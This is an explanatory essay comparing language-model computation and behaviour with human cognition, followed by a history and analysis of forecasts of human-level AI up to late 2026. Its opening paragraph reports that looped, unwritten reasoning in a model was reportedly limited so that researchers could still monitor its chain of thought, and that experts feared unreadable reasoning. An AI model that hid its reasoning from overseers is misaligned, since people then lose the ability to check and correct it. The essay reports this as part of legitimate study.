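GPT-6 Astra may have such a loop. According to Hashim, The Information cited an anonymous source in September 2026 as saying that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Mint's *Caution* says OpenAI reportedly limited the looping so that researchers could still monitor the model's written reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some experts feared the technique was a step towards reasoning nobody can read.

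If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down most of a long piece of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten gives one reason companies don't let a model loop until it has finished. Models learn to reason in words partly by reading people's written reasoning, and there is no similar supply of human reasoning in vectors.

A single pass through an ordinary transformer is still feed-forward. Even a pass that repeats some layers a fixed number of times is equivalent to a deeper feed-forward network in which several layers share weights. But the term has never described how a chatbot produces a whole answer, because each new pass takes the text generated so far as input. ChatGPT already worked this way when Hofstadter gave his interview in 2023, and reasoning models depend on it for much of their ability. Hofstadter was right to be surprised by how much one pass can do, but the long thinking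 he had in mind mostly takes many passes.

A language model that rereads its own output to continue its reasoning is somewhat like a person doing a long calculation on paper. But people can also keep a thought going without putting it into words, while an ordinary transformer can do this only for as many steps as its layers allow.

### Predicting brain activity

A model with enough steps to solve a problem may still solve it quite differently from a person. One way to look for similarities is to compare the activity inside a model with activity in the brain. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. In the largest set of recordings, volunteers read 627 sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through each model. Using 80% of the sentences, they fitted weighted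 sums of the model's internal numbers to the activity in the volunteers' language areas, then used those weights to predict the responses to the other 20%.

GPT-2 XL predicted nearly all the variation that any model could have predicted, given the noise in the scans. But the noise limited the correlation to only about 0.32, so even a model that reached that limit would have left roughly nine-tenths of the variance unexplained. Some models also did fairly well with random weights, before they had learned anything about language.

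Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found a more serious problem in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). The sentences came in short passages, and the usual random split put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so a scan taken during one sentence helps predict the scan for a neighbouring sentence. With this split, a model that encoded only which sentences were close together did better than GPT-2 XL. When they kept whole passages out of the fitting set, simple features such as a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words accounted for much of what GPT-2 XL could predict.

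*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, is better evidence of a real connection. They fitted GPT-2 XL to the brain responses of people reading 1,000 sentences, then used it to choose new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses. In other volunteers, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised activity in the language areas by about 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses lowered it by about 98%. The model had captured something about sentences that matters to the brain, because its risky predictions about new people came true.

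Even this doesn't show that the model and the brain process sentences in the same way. A thermometer and a field of crickets both respond to heat, so the speed of the chirping helps predict the temperature reading, but they share no mechanism. The model and the brain respond to the same sentences, and that alone would produce some correlation. Brain scans of this kind also blur activity over several seconds, so they can't show whether the underlying signals travelled in loops, and answering Hofstadter's question requires knowing that.

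### Predicting choices and mistakes

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues compared the behaviour of models and people in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, along with more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict these choices, named the resulting model Centaur, and tested it on participants whose data they had left out of training.

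By the error measure used in training language models, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. So Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the psychologists' models gave about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments. It also coped when flying carpets replaced the spaceships in a cover story.

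Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of the mind. In a memory test where people can usually repeat about seven digits, Centaur repeated as many as 256. In a reaction-time test, it gave its response time as one millisecond. The memory result follows from Centaur's design, because a transformer has access to every digit in the text and would imitate human forgetting only if trained to do so.

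Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised another doubt in 2025 by changing the instructions so that anyone who understood them would give the same response every time. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It may have learned patterns in sequences of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat an option that has just earned a reward, which it can use without understanding the task.

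Binz and Schulz's results are still useful. If a general model predicts choices better than a theory does, people's behaviour contains regularities that the theory missed, and psychologists can look for them. But the memory test shows that Centaur matches people within the kinds of experiment it trained on and may have none of their limitations in other kinds.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that language models should find a task harder when its correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the probability has nothing to do with the task. One of their tests was a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps for any sentence, but GPT-4 got 51% of the answers right when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When it was wrong, it often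 gave a more ordinary sentence instead.

A program that applied the cipher as a rule would show no such difference. People would probably show some, since they also tend to see the words they expect, which is why proofreaders miss errors. But a person decoding one letter at a time on paper could correct for this, which GPT-4 mostly failed to do.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, with especially large gains on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was improbable. Training the model to reason had reduced the effect of probability but not removed it. Models from 2026 would presumably score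 much higher, particularly if they could run code, but a high score would not by itself show that the effect had gone, because it might still appear on harder tasks.

### Words heard and words read

Models and people differ most clearly in how much language they need to learn from. Zhu and colleagues trained their small looped models on 7.7 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 58,000 times the 100 million words that a ten-year-old might have heard. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need about 88,000 years to read it all.

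The comparison is a little unfair, because the models' training text covers medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages, far more than any ten-year-old knows. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights, so some of the model's training may correspond to evolution more than to childhood. Once trained, a model can learn a new word from a single sentence, as the children in Berko's study could. But the BabyLM models did well on grammar after training on a tiny fraction as much text, so the extra data must mostly teach other things, such as facts and reasoning.

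Children also see and touch what people are talking about. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. The estimate is very rough. Earlier, in 2024, he assumed ten times as many bytes per second and concluded that the child had seen fifty times more data than a model. Children born blind also learn to talk well, so the quantity of visual data can't be what allows children to learn language from so few words.

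Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match what he saw with what people said around him. It then picked the right picture for a word from four options about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is an achievement for so little data, but the words were mostly names for visible things, so the result doesn't explain how a child goes on to learn words like "tomorrow".

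### Acting in the world

LeCun thinks the data gap comes from what the models learn to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a particular action. The machine could then plan by trying out actions in the model. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, because they already know how objects move and what happens to a car that leaves the road at a bend. In his view, predicting text can't supply this knowledge, since people rarely write down what everybody can see.

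He also argues that errors accumulate, as they would in the Tower of Hanoi. If every token has a small chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. This objection is weaker now, because reasoning models write very long chains of thought and backtrack to correct some of their mistakes. Most errors are therefore recoverable, which the argument assumes they are not.

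The argument about world models is harder to settle. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal vectors with an error of under 2%, and when they altered the position encoded there, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. So predicting a sequence can produce a usable model of what generated it.

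Keyon Vafa and colleagues found limits to such models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a taxi driver who knew the real map could have driven around the closures.

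Both studies used small networks that learned from a single kind of sequence, so they are weak evidence about what a large model knows. But they show why LeCun's objection needs testing with detours as well as ordinary journeys. His own approach has had some success. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, plus 62 hours of robot data. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in a laboratory it had never seen, though driving or housework would be a much harder test.

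Sutton's complaint that language models only imitate people would apply even to a perfect imitator. It would have no goal of its own, and when it correctly predicted that a person would say something false, events in the world wouldn't correct it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, describe the alternative of systems that learn mainly by acting and observing the results.

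Reasoning models already do some of this. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by having a language model attempt problems and rewarding it for correct answers, without giving it human solutions to copy at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had learned from the consequences of what it wrote, at least where a program could check the answer. But it started as a network trained on human text, and without that training it would hardly ever have produced a correct answer to reward. This suggests that imitation can prepare a model well for learning from experience, though Sutton doubts it.

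His criticism is stronger once training ends. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, whereas an employee gets better at a job over six months. The model can keep notes and reread them, which helps a great deal in an unfamiliar game, but notes can hold only what the model can put into text, and a skill such as driving is difficult to write down. A model that updated its own weights from its daily work, without losing what it already knew, would meet most of this objection even if it were still a feed-forward network.

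## How predictions of human-level AI have moved since 1957

Most forecasts of human-level AI are about when machines will be able to do all the work people do, which they could do without thinking as people do. Herbert Simon made one of the earliest forecasts in a November 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem, one would compose music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

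Chess took 40 years. In the meantime other researchers made broader predictions, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, has collected the wording of many of them:

| Made in | By | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines will be capable "of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 |
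| 1965 | I. J. Good | "An ultraintelligent machine will be built" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Attributed to Minsky | A machine will have "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | There will be "computers with humanlike abilities" | About 2010 |

Simon's 1965 prediction is the closest to the questions in today's surveys, because it covers all work and leaves open how the machine does it. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, predicted a more capable machine. His ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. But he called it only "more probable than not", which allows up to a one in two chance that it wouldn't happen. Minsky's 1967 statement is the hardest to score,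 because nobody can say exactly when a problem is substantially solved, and the archive has to assume that a generation lasts 30 years.

The 1970 remark comes from an article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. The remark would also have been a big change from Minsky's forecast three years earlier, which had allowed a generation.

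Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecast on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching a brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers did reach it before 2010, but nobody had a program that made one humanlike.

A collection of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, and this one is sometimes strict about what counts as a failure. It counts the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as wrong from 2023, because he wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. But in the same essay, Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and by that wording his prediction hasn't failed yet.

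### Lighthill and Michie

The famous optimists were not typical of their time. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had yet had the impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at each step, it must consider 27,000 sequences to look three steps ahead and 729 million to look six ahead, so a method that works on a toy problem may be hopeless on a real one.

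Lighthill reported, with obvious disbelief, that respected scientists had written to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He gave no date of his own for human-level AI. British funding for AI shrank after his report.

One of Lighthill's main opponents was Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. In 1972 Michie had asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all of them expected it eventually, but most thought it would take 50 years or more, which meant 2022 at the earliest. Around the time *Life* printed "three to eight years", then, a typical researcher in or near the field expected human-level AI to arrive only after their own career had ended. Hofstadter expected it to take even longer, on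 the order of hundreds of years.

### Always twenty years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this idea in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. More than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

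They also tested the more cynical idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it, but the data did not support this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested that twenty years is attractive because it is close enough to get attention, far enough away to allow for several breakthroughs, and about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers.

The clustering is real but fairly loose, since nearly two-thirds of the dates fell outside that ten-year window. Armstrong and Sotala also had to use some judgement to turn vague sentences into years. The bigger problem is the sample, because people who publish a date for human-level AI mostly have something exciting to announce, and a researcher who thinks it is 80 years off has little reason to write an article about it. Surveying everyone in a field avoids much of this problem.

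### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run such a survey four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them for it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is part of the role.

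AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains how the answers turn into a single year:

1. The survey assigns each respondent at random to one of two versions. In one, they say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the other, they give the chance that it will exist within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.
2. In both versions each person supplies three points. The analysts fit a smooth curve through them, which gives that person's probability for every future year.
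3. They average all the curves, year by year.
4. The year in which the average reaches 50% is the result.

The curve comes from a family called the gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here F(t) is the chance that HLMI exists within t years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When k is 1, the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). With θ at 30 years, this gives 28% after 10 years, 49% after 20 and 81% after 50. A respondent who gave those three probabilities, but never named a year, would get a 50% date about 21 years away.

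The result is the median of an average curve, though newspapers usually call it the median expert's forecast. Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2050 and 2100 respectively, and put its chance of arriving by 2040 at 85%, 40% and 25%. The average for 2040 is 50%, so the survey would report 2040, ten years before the middle person's date. The averaged curve can also give a later date than the median expert. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for automating all labour in the first survey was 100 years, while the averaged curve took about 120 years to reach 50%.

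A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so someone who thinks HLMI may never happen can only show it by giving low probabilities, which the curve turns into a very late date.

People who fill in probabilities for fixed years tend to give later dates than people who fill in years for fixed probabilities, even though both versions of the question ask about the same belief. Averaging the two versions hides this disagreement without resolving it. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Tom Adamczewski recommends quoting a range instead of one year. His range gives full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

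Respondents disagree with one another at least as much. In 2016, those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74 years.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against the complaint that only worried people answer it. The invitation mentions the future of AI progress but no risks, and respondents are paid. In 2023 about 15% of the 20,000 people invited took part, a respectable rate for a mailing of that size. Only about one in ten respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply. People with a first degree from Asia were 16% less likely, and because they expected HLMI sooner, a perfectly balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results by Sandkühler, Stewart and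 colleagues, found that most groups replied at similar rates.

The survey is a decent measure of what published AI researchers think, but they may not be able to forecast human-level AI well. AI Impacts admits that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

### From 2061 to 2042

The averaged curve from 2016 reached 50% in 2061. By 2022 that date had hardly moved, to 2059 or 2060 depending on the account. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, gives a much earlier date of 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports its result as 2042.

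The predicted distance to HLMI shrank from 45 years to about 37, then 24, then 18, so this series does not fit the joke about twenty years. If the distance had stayed the same, the 2024 survey would have given 2069. Over the first six years, the distance shrank only because time passed, as it should when nothing surprises the forecasters. Over the next two and a half years, the predicted date itself moved about 18 years earlier. Most of that shift came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

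Part of the jump could come from a change in who answered. Until 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences, and from 2023 to authors from six venues. It found that the wider group gave similar answers about the risk of extinction, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the group's forecasts of human-level AI were similar too. The change can't explain the second drop, from 2047 to 2042, because the list of venues stayed the same.

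The latest figure is less current than its publication date suggests, because respondents answered before any 2025 or 2026 model was released. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10% before it removed people invited by mistake. The researchers who ran the survey also think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

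### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about full automation of labour instead of HLMI. This requires that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the criterion is again feasibility. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. The dates should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

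In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained how odd it would be if both answers were right. For two generations, machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still be unable to do some jobs. The researchers who ran the survey, whom he quotes, admit that they don't know what causes the gap but suspect the framing of the questions.

The order of the questions is one likely cause. People in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a very hard case in mind when they gave a date for all jobs. The phrase "every task" covers the same hard cases but doesn't bring any of them to mind.

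Considering jobs separately should make a careful person more doubtful that all of them will be automatable by a given date. Suppose someone picks ten difficult jobs and gives each a 90% chance of being automatable by some date. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable is only about 35%. The same reasoning applies to tasks, which are far more numerous. On this view, the people who gave later dates had thought a little harder about the question than those who gave earlier ones, who were reacting to an abstract phrase. But a respondent who pictured a priest or a nursery teacher could also have considered whether the public would accept a machine in the job, which the instructions said to ignore. That would make the occupation dates too late.

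The 2024 survey has another inconsistency. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the survey's median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Proving theorems is a task, so it can't come 12 years after machines can do every task. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

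The respondents evidently did not have one settled date in mind when they answered the different questions. The direction of change is easier to trust than any single year. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date for every task moved earlier by about 18 years and the date for every occupation by 66. From 2016 to 2022, however, the two dates moved in opposite directions, with the date for every occupation moving later, from about 2138 to 2164.

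### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys the same group of people, so its results can't change merely because different people replied. The group includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, FRI asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports the definition as a system that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

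Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. Their overall 50% date would fall some time after 2050, when the probability assuming arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5%. News reports that leave out the condition make the panel sound more confident than it was.

The panel expected some things much sooner. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts therefore expect roughly two decades between a machine that can do a day's programming and one that can do nearly all office work. Their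 disagreement with the AI companies is clearer from that gap than from the 2050 date.

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus and update them at any time. The site has two long-running questions about AGI. The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a pass in a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

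In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought the harder event was about fifty years away. By the start of 2025 their median was about 2031. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, while forecasts from researchers and companies had mostly moved earlier. The median for the weaker question was August 2028. A Metaculus date can slip for practical reasons, since someone has to build the robot and run the tests, and a company whose model could pass them may not bother.

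Loose definitions produce much earlier dates. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five, which puts the median around 2030. The sample is small, and the definition does not require the machine to be good at everything or cheaper than a person.

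The investor Nathan Benaich went further that month, ending the list of predictions for the next year in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee's objection seems to me only partly right, because the report presents "AGI 2027" more as a slogan than as a measurement. Still, without a definition, nobody will be able to judge whether the prediction was right.

### The shortest forecasts

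The AI Futures Project, a small group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates of any detailed forecast. It forecasts a series of milestones instead of AGI. Lee reports the group's April 2026 forecasts for one of these, an automated coder, which is an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

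The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November all of them forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

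The main trigger was a report on Anthropic by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the report's estimates into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their own detailed model gave February 2027 after they adjusted it to match METR's estimate. They said they had published quickly and might have made errors.

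Other close observers changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, on 18 November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly thought the extreme dangers were a few years away, not a few months. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate behind the new dates.

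### Which dates can be compared

| Source | Asked | Who answered | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | A computing system has adult human intelligence | 2022 or later |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2059 or 2060 |
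| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio.hu | Dec 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Part of the same sample | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | About 2138 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Part of the same sample | Every occupation | 2164 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Part of the same sample | Every occupation | 2116 |
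| AI Impacts, via Portfolio.hu | Dec 2024 | Part of the same sample | Every occupation | 2098 |
| FRI, via Lee | Apr–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI beats the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI, via Lee | Apr–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes four tests, including a text Turing test and a video game | Aug 2028 |
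| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Oct 2032 |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | Oct 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI does a broad range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | About 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | The AI Futures Project's forecasters | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | 2027 |

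The four HLMI rows can be compared with one another because they use the same question and the same kind of respondent, although the choice of venues widened from 2023. The four rows on occupations can also be compared with one another, as can the two FRI rows. The Metaculus question on the model car can be compared with its own earlier values. No other pair of rows measures the same thing, so the last column does not show that the forecast fell from 2050 in May 2026 to 2027 in November.

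Some of the other rows still allow a rough comparison, because one event should come before another. AI that can replace an AI company's researchers may not be able to do surgery or plumbing, so a forecast of 2027 for the first is compatible with a much later date for HLMI. The FRI panel's forecast is harder to reconcile with that of AI Impacts' respondents. FRI's definition of AGI excludes physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, which should make it easier to reach than HLMI. Yet FRI's experts gave a later date, even though they answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress. FRI's higher standard of beating the top 10% of professionals may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably a real disagreement between the two groups, or another effect of how each survey worded its question.

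## Why forecasters changed their estimates, and how accurate they were

Survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive can shift by decades without any respondent explaining why. Forecasters who revise their estimates in public usually give reasons, which others can compare with the new dates.

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton said he used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder). His new estimate was 5 to 20 years. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) attributes the change to his comparison of AI models with the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton put the models behind ChatGPT at no more than a trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so it might have a better learning algorithm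 than the brain. Hinton also argued that copies of a model can instantly share whatever one of them learns, while a person who understands quantum mechanics can only teach it slowly (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

The argument about copies is stronger because it follows from digital hardware. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge shows that it can store a lot in few connections, but not that it learns more from each page than a person does. Neither argument is a basis for estimating how long human-level AI will take.

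In April 2025 Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years for superintelligence, or 2029 to 2044, and said that AI had developed faster than he had expected. His 2023 range was 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, so if both ranges refer to the same event, his forecast had moved a year later. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nevertheless calls the 2025 forecast a significant acceleration.

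Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, similarly shortened his forecast in 2023. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, probably without any new principle, although his own papers had argued that such reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing. He changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

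Bengio's reasoning supports an earlier date more directly than Hinton's. If more computing power and data can do what seemed to require a new idea, researchers don't have to wait for one. Bengio also mentions that he had spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap, and researchers tend to be hopeful about their own methods.

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the two men reached their conclusions without talking to each other. But both were reacting to the same few products in the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

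### Hassabis's moving date

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has revised his estimate several times in less than a year:

| When | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| About June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
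| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The first and last rows come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." However, Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said in April that his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years.

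Tom's Guide attributes some of Hassabis's new confidence to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. But in January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. He named continual learning (updating a model's knowledge as it works), along with better memory and long-term planning. His list in April was much the same. Neither Tom's Guide nor Free Press Journal mentions a breakthrough on any of these since then, so his published reasons don't fully explain why he changed his date so much.

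### Kokotajlo's later and earlier dates

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2027, and his own median was 2028. By that November he was saying "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, the group's correction, says the newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median. The two can differ even in a single forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest later, thinks 2027 is the most likely year but has a median of 2029.

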